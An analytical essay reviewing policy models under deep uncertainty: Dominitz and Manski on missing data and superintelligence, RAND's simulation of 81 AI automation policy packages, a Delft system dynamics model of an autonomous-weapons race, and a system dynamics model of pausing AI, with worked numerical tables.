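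Someone who maximizes expected utility can reply that the villagers need no new rule. If they don't fully trust the evidence, they should raise the probability to 3 percent, and expected utility will also favour G. This is a fair reply, and it narrows the dispute to how the villagers should arrive at the probability. A survey of nearby lakes can hardly distinguish half a percent from 3 percent, yet the choice between A and G depends on the difference. G is attractive because the villagers lose only 8 if their caution proves unnecessary. If they would lose 100, they would have to think much harder about how likely a low threshold is, even if they used a measure of robustness.

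### Missing data and superintelligence

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that current AI methods will lead to a system capable enough to settle such questions. They are economists who study identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that do not shrink as a sample grows. Their main examples involve missing data, such as the opinions of people who don't answer a survey or the results of a policy that nobody tried.

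Dominitz and Manski describe a decision by a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a measure of welfare for each action in each state. The decision maker should first discard any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The decision maker can then choose among the remaining actions by maximin (the best worst case), by minimax regret (the smallest maximum regret), or by maximizing expected welfare with subjective probabilities (the Bayesian criterion). Suppose an old treatment helps 50 percent of patients and a new one helps somewhere between 40 and 80 percent. Maximin selects the old treatment, because the new one could help only 40 percent. Minimax regret selects the new one, because choosing it loses at most 10 points and refusing it could lose 30. The Bayesian choice depends on the subjective probabilities. Dominitz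 and Manski find minimax regret appealing and have used it in their own work, but they don't consider any of the three a more intelligent choice than the others.

They associate intelligence instead with choosing a realistic set of states. If the set is too small, the decision maker assumes knowledge that nobody has, and if it is too large, the decision maker ignores credible information. In a May 2024 opinion poll, for example, 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded. With no assumptions about the non-respondents, true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Pollsters who assume that non-respondents resemble respondents get a single figure, 54.4 percent. If the two groups could differ by up to 5 points in either direction, the range would be about 49.5 to 59.3 percent, which leaves open whether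 Trump had a majority. Contacting more people would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that people have less reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

Dominitz and Manski found that machine-learning researchers mostly handle missing data as pollsters do, by filling the gaps with values that resemble the data they have. They found no published work that used weaker assumptions that leave a range of answers. They conclude that current kinds of AI will not be better than people at finding credible assumptions, though they allow that a different kind might be. They also reject a shortcut from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical definition of intelligence gives simpler environments a higher probability. Dominitz and Manski see no serious reason to think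 that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

Dominitz and Manski's argument about data is stronger than their prediction about AI. No reasoner, however capable, can work out from a poll alone what the people who refused to answer think. But their evidence about AI comes from reading research papers, and they did not test whether AI systems choose worse assumptions than experts do. They accept that a different type of data can narrow the range of possible values, such as tax records for people who won't state their income. An AI system that was better than people at finding such records or designing follow-up surveys would reduce the uncertainty without contradicting their analysis. The same limit on what data can show applies to plans for advanced AI, which Dominitz and Manski did not study. A government that signs a treaty will never observe what would have happened without it,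 and however much data it collects under the treaty, it can't estimate this without making some assumption.

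## RAND's test of 81 automation policies

RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), published in May 2025, tested 81 combinations of policies that governments could use to influence how AI spreads through an economy. The villagers in the lake model, by comparison, can change only how much pollution they add. The study used robust decision making to look for policies that would keep the economy growing while limiting inequality, however fast AI progressed. This was urgent because competition between the United States and China could push AI into widespread use before governments had a coherent policy.

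### Replacing workers and improving machines

Sytsma's economic model separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces human labour in tasks that people still do, as when a hospital lets software read scans that a radiologist used to read. Vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out, as when the hospital later installs a faster and more accurate version of that software.

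The two kinds of automation can push inequality in opposite directions. Jones and Liu (2022) drew the same distinction in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, and their equations show why the effects differ. Capital's share of national income is β ÷ Z, where β is the share of tasks that machines perform and Z is an index of how productive the machines are at those tasks. Labour receives the rest. Automating more tasks therefore raises capital's share, while improving the machines lowers it.

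The second effect occurs because the tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. In 2018 a single combine harvester brought in 2.6 million kilograms of corn in 12 hours, but cheap harvesting hasn't led people to eat vastly more corn. The price falls faster than the quantity grows, so a larger share of spending goes to work that machines can't do.

To illustrate the size of these effects with invented numbers, suppose the elasticity of substitution is one half. This means that when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. In Jones and Liu's model, output per worker is then proportional to (1 − β/Z) ÷ (1 − β)².

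| | Tasks automated (β) | Machine index (Z) | Output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1.25 | 100 | 60% |
| Vertical automation only | 50% | 2.5 | 133 | 80% |
| Horizontal automation only | 60% | 1.25 | 135 | 52% |
| Both | 60% | 2.5 | 198 | 76% |

(Doubling Z here means that each unit of capital does four times as much work.)

Vertical and horizontal automation raise output by nearly the same amount, but one increases labour's share and the other reduces it. Together they add 98 to output, compared with 68 for the sum of their separate gains, because improving machines raises output more when machines do more of the work.

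### The packages and the futures

In Sytsma's model, the speed of each kind of automation depends partly on policy. A government can encourage or discourage each kind, and a package is one combination of these incentives and disincentives. The 81 packages could come from four levers with three settings each (3⁴ = 81) or two levers with nine settings each. RAND suggests that governments could use existing institutions, including the tax system, professional standards and labour organizations.

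Sytsma ran the packages through thousands of futures that differed in the rate of automation, the improvement in productivity and how much tasks complement each other. Testing all 81 packages in even 2,000 futures would take 162,000 runs.

The measures were annual growth in income and in inequality, and the regret and robustness of each package. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios. This probability, like any calculated from simulated futures, depends on which futures the analyst samples.

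### Strong support for vertical automation

All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever objective Sytsma used to rank them. This is the study's clearest result, and the Jones and Liu model may explain it. In that model, better machines raise both output and labour's share, so a government can support them whether it wants growth or equality. They also reduce how much labour's share falls with horizontal automation. In the example, raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 60 percent lowers labour's share by 8 points if Z is 1.25, but by only 1 point if Z is 10.

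Historical evidence supports this. In preliminary work on key sectors of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that productivity growth has come mainly from improvements in capital. Within a given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They conclude that the main benefit of automating a task is that a rapidly improving machine replaces a slowly improving human. That supports the vertical incentive, but it also means that a government that holds back horizontal automation gives up the future gains from machines improving at the tasks it keeps them from doing.

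Among the best packages, comprehensive ones strongly encouraged both vertical and horizontal automation, while targeted ones encouraged vertical automation and moderated horizontal automation, the spread of automation to new tasks. According to Sytsma, the choice between them depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. This makes sense because a subsidy for replacing workers adds little if firms are already replacing them quickly.

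Sytsma suggests an "asymmetric approach" for governments that want at least to maintain historical growth while managing inequality. It combines strong incentives for vertical automation with moderate constraints on horizontal automation. RAND's newsletter item about the study, *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), quotes Sytsma as saying that policymakers can make informed choices about incentives now, without knowing exactly how AI will develop.

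The choice between comprehensive and targeted support is harder to make in advance, because it depends on facts about automation that may emerge late. *GATE* (2025), an economic model that derives automation from investment in computing power, includes an option in which the planner considers several possible paths of automation. The paths look identical up to a certain point, after which one continues to full automation and the others level off. Until they separate, the planner cannot learn from monitoring which path the economy is on. A government in that position would do better with a package it can revise than with a permanent commitment to either kind of support.

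### Fewer routes to faster growth

Several kinds of package could achieve moderate growth in Sytsma's simulations. Fewer packages reached higher growth targets, and they did so under more specific technological conditions, even when Sytsma allowed inequality to grow more. The highest targets were for "transformative" growth, fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy.

The formula from Jones and Liu gives one possible explanation. The table below shows output as a multiple of its starting level for 16 combinations of horizontal and vertical progress.

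| Tasks automated | Z = 1.25 | Z = 2.5 | Z = 5 | Z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 9.6 |

If the target is to raise output by a quarter, 15 of the 16 combinations reach it, and a government can rely on either kind of automation alone. Seven combinations triple output, and all seven require machines to do at least 70 percent of the tasks. Only three raise output fivefold, and these require both 80 percent automation and better machines.

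With half the tasks automated, vertical automation can raise output only up to a limit, however good the machines become, because people still have to do the other half. The limit depends on how well tasks can substitute for each other. For an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 and a starting labour share of 60 percent, output can reach at most (1 ÷ 0.6)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times its starting level. Perfect machines would add 19 percent to output if σ is one quarter, 67 percent if it is one half, and 178 percent if it is two thirds. A planner who is wrong about σ could therefore badly misjudge what the vertical incentive can achieve, even if the incentive works as intended.

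A more ambitious target therefore makes a plan more fragile. A government that needs output to rise by a quarter can still reach its target if progress in one of the two kinds of automation is disappointing, but one that needs a fivefold rise has to succeed at both. If it builds its budget or defence plans around that growth, a shortfall in either kind could upset all of those plans.

### If only half the package works

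Sytsma's main findings are about which package a government should choose. A planner also needs to know what happens if only part of the recommended package works. The simulations may already contain some of this information, because a grid of packages is likely to include weaker versions of the best ones. Comparing the recommended package with the same package minus its strong vertical incentive would show how much the results depend on that incentive. This comparison would not show the effect of a subsidy that starts five years late or a constraint that firms evade.

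The Jones and Liu formula can provide a rough test of the asymmetric approach. Suppose that, without any policy, automation would rise from 50 to 60 percent of tasks and Z from 1.25 to 1.5. The incentive is meant to raise Z to 2.5 instead, and the constraint to hold automation to 55 percent. The government wants output of at least 150 and a labour share of at least 65 percent.

| What happens | Output | Labour's share | Meets both aims? |
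|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 156 | 60% | No |
| Both parts work | 160 | 78% | Yes |
| Only the vertical incentive works | 198 | 76% | Yes |
| Only the horizontal constraint works | 130 | 63% | No |
| Firms claim the subsidy for replacing workers | 247 | 53% | No |

The package depends more on the vertical incentive than on the constraint. It still meets both aims if the constraint fails, but if the incentive fails while the constraint works, output is lower than with no policy at all.

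In the last row, firms describe job-replacing projects as upgrades, and automation reaches 70 percent of tasks while Z rises only to 1.5. A government that looked only at growth would consider the package a success. This failure is plausible because the approach requires officials to tell the two kinds of automation apart. Sytsma recommends research on better ways to distinguish them at the level of a firm or industry, which suggests that current measures are inadequate. The distinction may be especially hard to draw for AI, since one software update can make a tool better at its existing tasks and also able to do new ones.

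The same formula also gives a reason to doubt the constraint. Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share, so they rise from 60 to 125 if both parts work. They reach 150 if the constraint fails, and 132 even in the last row. On these numbers, workers earn more without the constraint. But Jones and Liu model a single representative household that always supplies the same amount of labour, so their model leaves out job losses and unequal share ownership. The case for slowing horizontal automation has to rest on those harms.

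A partly achieved AI plan can also bring much less than half its intended benefit. A later study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), used random simulations of 2025 to 2045 to compare an economy that restricts AI to assistive tools with one that allows autonomous agents. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the agent economy had a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Partial integration brought smaller improvements, which Sytsma took to mean that a complete transformation leads to a different kind of growth.

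### From economic policy to plans for advanced AI

RAND lists automation rates, productivity improvements and the complementarity of tasks as the main uncertainties in the 81-package study. The list omits loss of control over AI systems, deliberate misuse and political failure, and RAND presents rivalry with China as the reason to act quickly. The outcome measures are also economic, so an AI-assisted attack would affect a package's score only if the model translated the damage into lower income or greater inequality. The study can help a finance ministry choose incentives, but a high robustness score is not evidence that a package is safe in other respects.

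The strongest recommendation could conflict with a safety plan. If AI systems already write much of the code used in AI research, making them better at it counts as vertical automation, which the best packages would strongly encourage. People who worry about losing control of AI may want to slow down that kind of progress. A government could exclude AI research from the subsidy, but it would then have to retest the package without the growth this research would have brought.

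In the later study, Sytsma explicitly assumes for the agent scenario that people have solved AI safety and alignment and that there are no major transition costs. Under these assumptions, the agent economy grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the tool economy, with a median difference of 2.6 points, and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably account for much of the difference.

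Sytsma also calculates that restricting AI to tools would be justified only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. If an AI catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 20 years of GDP, for example, the restriction would have to lower the chance of one by at least 6 to 14 percentage points. This calculation is useful because people who disagree about the danger can debate whether the restriction would reduce it by that much.

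The packages consist of incentives and disincentives for automation, but a government could also let automation spread and redistribute the proceeds. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. An equal payment leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, so its effect on that measure of inequality depends on who pays the taxes that fund it. If the payment is fixed in money terms, it also becomes irrelevant as the economy grows. Adding packages with well-funded transfers could change the regret of the asymmetric approach, because regret depends on which alternatives a policy is compared with.

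The range of growth rates needs to be wide as well. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of national income instead of 60, and almost 20 percent of those who did cognitive work have no job. A test of automation policy in late 2026 should cover both ends of this range and include the unemployment that Jones and Liu's model leaves out.

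In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls to 45 percent, which in Jones and Liu's terms means that β ÷ Z has risen from 0.40 to 0.55. To bring the share back to 60 percent without slowing horizontal automation, the vertical incentive would have to make Z 37.5 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Over four years, that is about 8 percent a year on top of the improvement already under way. This estimate is rough because the two models differ, but few tax incentives are likely to have such a large effect so quickly.

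Governments would need indicators to tell which of these scenarios was unfolding. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) draws on disagreements between groups of forecasters to identify indicators that policymakers should track, along with policies that hold up across the groups' scenarios. The patient group expects unreliable systems and slow organizational change to hold back adoption, the excited group expects AI to create large numbers of new jobs, and the alarmed group fears that AI will take over some jobs entirely. For the asymmetric approach, the most useful indicator would show whether subsidized firms were improving their machines or replacing their workers. Sytsma says researchers still need to develop this measurement.

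## A Dutch model of a race for autonomous weapons

RAND's automation study did not model the rivalry between the United States and China, but Laura Wilmes simulated a rivalry of this kind as a master's student at Delft University of Technology. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) describes two invented states that compete to build autonomous weapons, such as drones that need little human control. She did the work at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a defence unit. Wilmes and van Waas (2024) published a shorter account for NATO, *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*. They wanted to know when the competition becomes an arms race and what either state can do about it. The study gives some evidence on partly achieved plans, because Wilmes introduced the same arms control measure at three different dates and tested each half of a two-part strategy alone.

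### Stocks, flows and feedback

Wilmes used system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that build up over time. A stock is an amount that accumulates, like water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. A state's fleet of autonomous weapons is a stock:

fleet next year = fleet this year + deliveries − retirements

Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. A balancing loop counteracts a change, while in a reinforcing loop growth leads to more growth. An arms race combines two balancing loops into a reinforcing one. Each state buys weapons only to restore its position relative to the other, but every purchase gives the other state a reason to buy more.

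Delays determine how fast this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A wants 20 percent more weapons than State B, and B wants as many as A. Each full round of responses increases both fleets by 20 percent. If each state takes a year to respond, a round takes two years, and the fleets grow by 58 percent in five years. If each takes two years, they grow by 26 percent.

The full model covers 30 years and has three subsystems, which are the same for both states:

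- **Capability build-up.** Each state estimates the size of the other's fleet, decides how large a margin it wants and orders weapons. These move from a stock under development to a stock in service, and eventually retire.
- **Technological development.** The quality of the weapons depends on progress in AI, skilled staff, and components such as chips and sensors. A state with better weapons feels less need for more of them.
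- **Capability planning.** Each state divides its defence budget between autonomous weapons, other equipment and personnel. If the budget cannot pay for the weapons it wants, it spends a larger share of GDP on defence.

Economic growth and progress in AI come from outside the model, so an arms race cannot speed them up or slow them down.

### The leader and the rising state

State A leads, with a larger economy and better weapons. State B is poorer but growing faster. Wilmes took some of the ranges for the uncertain inputs from data on defence spending and estimated others, with advice from Dutch defence experts.

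| Uncertain input | Leader (A) | Rising state (B) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Share of GDP spent on defence at the start | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| Share of defence budget for autonomous weapons | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
| Autonomous weapons at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Operators needed per weapon | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
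| Time to change the desired margin over the rival | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |

Wilmes ran the model in 5,000 futures with no strategy and 1,000 with each strategy, using a sampling method that covers each range evenly. The ranges are wide but don't fit every rivalry. China's economy, for example, is many times larger than the upper limit for B's economy.

The model represents the leader's higher ethical standards as more operators per weapon and longer training. Human control therefore costs money in the model but brings no benefit, such as fewer mistakes. This assumption largely explains why Wilmes and van Waas warn that a leader that insists on more human control risks losing.

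### How often a race occurs

A run counts as an arms race if either state's defence spending, which Wilmes measures as a share of GDP, rises by more than 50 percent within five years. A rise from 1 to 1.6 percent of GDP is therefore a race, but a rise from 10 to 14 percent is not. Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that most runs lead to races, but in their results the share is about 40 percent. In 79 percent of the races, both states exceed the 50 percent threshold. The other races would not count under the stricter definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of at least two countries at once. That would leave races in about 32 percent of runs.

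Many of the races are also implausible. In two thirds of the races, at least one state spends more than 46 percent of its GDP on defence, although Wilmes considers even 10 percent hard to sustain. This is partly due to the range used for autonomous weapons' starting share of defence spending. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. About 99 percent of the model's runs start with a higher share than that for autonomous weapons, though AI and autonomous weapons are not the same category.

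Wilmes first used PRIM, the algorithm from the Californian water study, to look for the causes of the races, but the conditions it found covered only about a quarter of the races. Wilmes then compared the average inputs of runs with and without races. Races were more common when both states reacted quickly, B started with a weak military and B's AI improved fast.

Wilmes also grouped the races by how spending changed over time, using complex invariant distance, a measure of how much two curves differ that accounts for how jagged each one is. In the largest of the three clusters, with 93 percent of the races, the leader's spending rose steeply and then levelled off. In the two small clusters, the leader's spending either climbed sharply in the last ten years or stayed constant while B raced alone.

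According to Wilmes and van Waas, the leader and its rival will race unless the leader keeps a strong economy and the rival cannot build advanced weapons. The comparison of averages supports the second condition better than the first. The leader's economy grew slowly in the most extreme races, but on average it grew faster in runs with a race than in runs without one.

Each state's score is its number of weapons multiplied by their average effectiveness, and the state with the higher score after 30 years wins. The leader wins half of the runs without a race but only about a quarter of those with one. B catches up because it buys the newest technology and spends less on operators, while the leader still has many older weapons. This does not prove that racing makes the leader lose, because rapid progress in B's AI makes both a race and the leader's defeat more likely.

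### A cap at three dates

One strategy is an agreement between the two states to cap autonomy at level 5 on a ten-level scale. At that level, a weapon can suggest an action but needs human approval to carry it out. Wilmes tested a cap that applied from the start, one that began in year 15, and one that began as soon as either state passed level 5.

| Start of the cap | Runs with a race | Leader wins if there is a race | Leader wins if there is no race | Leader wins overall |
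|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Year 0 | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| When a state passes level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |

(The last column follows from the other three.)

The cap lowers the share of runs with a race by 16 percentage points if it applies from the start, by 10 if it begins in year 15 and by 8 if the states wait until one of them passes the limit. A late cap therefore keeps between half and five eighths of the benefit, so the loss is gradual. Some loss is unavoidable because a cap that begins in year 15 cannot prevent an earlier race. With only 1,000 runs of each, the difference between the two late caps could be due to chance.

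The cap that starts only after a state passes level 5 depends on a late signpost. The signpost tracks weapons in service, which lag behind AI research. In one run the cap took effect in year 24, when AI was already good enough for level 7. The states would have had an earlier warning if they had tracked AI development instead.

Wilmes and van Waas report a single result for the cap, races in 29 percent of runs, which matches the average of the three start dates. They conclude that the cap is bad for the leader because its share of victories in races falls from 26 to 12 percent. But the cap also makes races less frequent, and the leader does better when there is no race. Its overall chance of winning stays at about 40 percent if the cap starts in year 0 or year 15. On these figures, an early cap prevents two fifths of the races without reducing the leader's chance of winning.

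The cap does not prevent more races, because the states can still compete on the number of weapons. Weapons with less autonomy also need more operators, so the states compete in recruitment too. Wilmes and van Waas argue that removing competition on quality makes arms races worse, yet their figures show fewer races. The remaining races may be larger, but a count would not show this.

### Limiting the rival's components, staff or funding

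The leader can also try to hold B back. It can restrict B's access to components and skilled staff once B's weapons become as good as its own, restrict B's funding once B has as many weapons, or do both.

| What the leader restricts | Runs with a race | Leader wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Components and skilled staff | 35% | 41% |
| Funding | 14% | 66% |
| All three | 10% | 85% |

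(The last column again combines the results with and without a race.)

If a leader plans to restrict B's funding, components and staff, and the funding part fails, the share of runs with a race falls by 5 points instead of 30. If the part aimed at components and staff fails, the share still falls by 26 points. Preventing races therefore depends mostly on restricting B's funding. The leader needs both parts for the full gain in its chances of winning, which is 45 points. The gains from each part alone add up to only 27.

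Funding is also the hardest to restrict. Wilmes and van Waas suggest an information campaign that turns B's public against "killer robots", but admit that censorship could defeat it. They suggest export bans for components. They consider luring scientists away with better pay to reduce B's staff, and cite assassinations as another method states have used. The model includes none of these operations and assumes that every attempt succeeds at no cost, so the finding that hindering the rival works under most conditions applies only if the attempt to hinder it succeeds. Wilmes also didn't test components and staff separately, so there is no result for export controls alone.

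The leader can still lose by acting too slowly. In one run, the leader cut off B's funding whenever B had more weapons and restored it whenever B fell behind. B's fleet recovered repeatedly, and B won because the leader reacted too late when the quality of B's weapons improved.

When both states hinder each other, no run ends in a race and the leader wins 97 percent of the time. This is unsurprising if each can always block the other's funding. Wilmes and van Waas warn that the consequences of such disruption could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race.

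### Diplomacy, trade, third states and war

Some of the many omissions that Wilmes and van Waas list probably exaggerate the number of races. The model leaves out diplomacy, so a frightened state can do little except buy weapons. Talks that slowed the states' reactions would prevent some races, since quick reactions are one of the main causes. But the omission also makes the cap look better than it should, because both states obey it perfectly. Wilmes points out that inspectors can count nuclear weapons but not autonomy, and that armies can adapt civilian products. Cheating could therefore be easy, and the 24 percent for an early cap is a best case.

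Trade could ease tensions between two states that depend on each other, but one-sided dependence can raise them. Trade would also make an export ban costly for the leader. The model also omits the way military spending slows growth, so a state can spend half its GDP on weapons while its economy grows as before. Adding this balancing loop would probably remove many of the extreme races.

Third states could mediate, but they could also undermine both strategies. They can sell a rival the components the leader is trying to withhold, and Wilmes notes that Dutch chips have been found in Iranian drones that Russia used in Ukraine. They can also build weapons that a two-state cap would not cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of an Estonian ground vehicle with autonomous navigation that has been used in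 Ukraine.

War is the model's most important omission for judging the strategies. Wilmes considers the model valid only while neither state is at war, because war would completely change their spending. But killing a rival's scientists or crippling its defence budget could start a war. A strategy that prevented every arms race but made war more likely might be worse than doing nothing, and the model would not show this.

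### The assumptions in late 2026

A worldwide cap from the start is no longer possible, so the model's late caps are more relevant. In November 2026, UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final text, and the countries settled for "elaborate".

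The two leading powers have moved slightly closer to the kind of cap in the model. The US Treasury secretary said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Involvement is weaker than the approval that level 5 requires. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

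The United States is also restricting components. Some Chinese companies got around its export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which new rules now limit (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). In the model, restricting components and staff was the least effective way to hinder the rival, even when it was guaranteed to succeed. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the curbs to reduce China's access to chips in the short term but strengthen its incentive to develop its own. In the model, B does not respond this way, so the restrictions could become less effective over time than Wilmes's results suggest.

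Military AI may also spread faster than the model allows. In May 2026 the US Defence Department agreed with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. In the model, better technology arrives only with new weapons, which take 2 to 10 years to procure. If armies can upgrade their existing weapons with software, the leader's older fleet is less of a handicap than Wilmes assumed. But a state could also use a software update to break a cap on autonomy, long before inspectors noticed any new weapons.

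## A model of pausing AI, and proposals for larger models

Wilmes's arms race model lets two states adopt a cap on autonomous weapons without involving voters, campaigners or lobbyists. In early 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers spend three months on a research project, set out to model the politics this leaves out. The team planned to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, without assuming that a treaty was the best option. The work was mainly for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (Petillo, Ciurea and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which covers both national and international regulation.

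### From capability to regulation and back

Like Wilmes, the team used system dynamics. The model has three layers: the technology and its market, the harms people perceive, and the political response. Four main processes connect them.

| Process | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability growth | Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, which leads to better AI |
| Safety research | Better AI helps researchers learn to control AI, but also gives them more powerful systems to control |
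| Public grievance | Present harms and the fear of losing control anger the public, whose pressure leads to regulation that slows capability growth |
| Political conflict | Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and industry obstructs it |

Industry's resistance to a pause can also reinforce itself. As the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money to lobby against a pause, so development continues and the economy becomes more dependent. Voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary, and companies can redefine "safety" to cover only minor problems. A scandal can disrupt all of these processes.

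Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and Petillo and colleagues say that many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. They also replaced individual incidents with a smooth "incident rate", which may matter more than it seems. Suppose a parliament passes a law only when public anger exceeds 50 units. One disaster that causes 100 units of anger will produce a law, but ten incidents a year apart that each cause 10 units won't if the anger soon fades, even though the average over the decade is the same.

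### A diagram or a simulation?

Petillo and colleagues think the insight from a system dynamics model comes from working out what causes what. They use the simulation's output mainly to check consistency, whereas some modellers regard the output as the product and the diagram as a means of producing it. They began with plain-language stories about how AI, industry and politics affect each other, searched the literature for evidence, and then turned the stories into maps and equations. If the model produced an implausible result, they reconsidered the logic behind it.

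When the team had to calculate with their assumptions, they became uncomfortable with some they had not noticed before. Critics of system dynamics object that putting precise numbers on vague ideas makes the ideas look settled, but the team had the opposite experience. This is a good defence of building a model, but it is less reassuring for someone who opens the finished model, moves a slider and sees a neat curve without having gone through the arguments behind it.

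Using intuition as a check is also risky. A team that revises its model whenever a result looks wrong will fix some real mistakes, but it may also remove the surprises that Bankes valued in exploratory runs. It would be safer to keep the surprising run, find out which assumptions caused it, and change the model only if one of them is indefensible.

The team postponed sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results change when the inputs vary, because of limits on time and software. Users can adjust some inputs by hand, but nobody has reported which inputs determine whether regulation catches up with capability, which combinations of failures prevent it, or whether one campaign strategy holds up better than another. The model therefore can't yet show how much of a pause plan's benefit would remain if, say, public concern grew but enforcement was weak.

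Some of the team's conclusions need this missing analysis. Petillo and colleagues suggest that transparency and a fast response to incidents are among the most powerful influences in the model. The diagram alone can't establish this claim about sensitivity, though it is plausible because the route from an incident to a law has many steps, each with delays and losses. They also expect that results which depend on precise settings would indicate a modelling error. This is sometimes true, but a system with a real threshold also gives very different results for nearly identical inputs, as the team's own smaller model does.

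### When regulation catches up

The smaller model has a capacity that feeds on itself, such as AI capability, and a limiter that restrains it, such as regulation. Petillo and colleagues give its result in words: capacity levels off only if the gap between the two adds to the limiter faster than it adds to capacity. The simplest equations that fit this description are:

growth of capacity = *a* × gap

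growth of limiter = *k* × gap

The gap is capacity minus limiter, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

growth of gap = (*a* − *k*) × gap

A quantity that changes in proportion to itself grows or shrinks exponentially, so after *t* years the gap is its initial size times e^((*a* − *k*)*t*). If *k* is larger than *a*, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows by the same amount each year. If *k* is smaller, capacity grows exponentially. These are the three cases that the team reports. When the gap does close, adding up the growth over all future years gives:

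total growth of capacity = initial gap × *a* ÷ (*k* − *a*)

The table uses *a* = 0.5 per year and measures growth in initial gaps.

| *k* | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 40 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 0.45 | 6.5 | 64 | Unlimited |
| 0.40 | 8.6 | 268 | Unlimited |

This is a threshold loss, because a plan that relies on regulation to stop capability growth loses that benefit completely once *k* falls to *a*. The loss is steep even before that point, since total growth doubles each time the margin between *k* and *a* halves.

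The threshold is hard to see early on. After ten years, capability has grown by 3.9 times the initial gap at *k* = 0.55 and by 6.5 times at *k* = 0.45, and a government that watched only capability might not realize that it will never level off in the second case. The gap itself is a better signpost, because by then it has shrunk to 61 percent of its initial size in the first case and grown to 165 percent in the second. Measuring it would be difficult, though, since nobody has a common unit for AI capability and regulation.

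According to Petillo and colleagues, the other variables affect only the timing and the level at which capacity stops growing, not the shape of the curve. For a safety plan, that level may matter most. If AI becomes dangerous after capacity grows by 8 gaps, *k* = 0.55 is not enough, because growth doesn't stop until 10. Delay also raises the level. If *k* is 0.6 but regulators do nothing for the first two years, the gap grows 2.7-fold before they start, and total growth is about 15 gaps instead of 5.

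The equations can also show why several weak steps are worse than one. Suppose *k* would be 1 if every harm led fully to regulation, but five steps lie between the two: people learn of an incident, become concerned, press politicians, get a law passed and see it enforced. If each step passes on 90 percent of what reaches it, *k* is 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

| Steps that pass on only 80 percent | *k* | Total growth in initial gaps |
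|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 5.5 |
| Any one | 0.525 | 20 |
| Any two | 0.467 | Unlimited |

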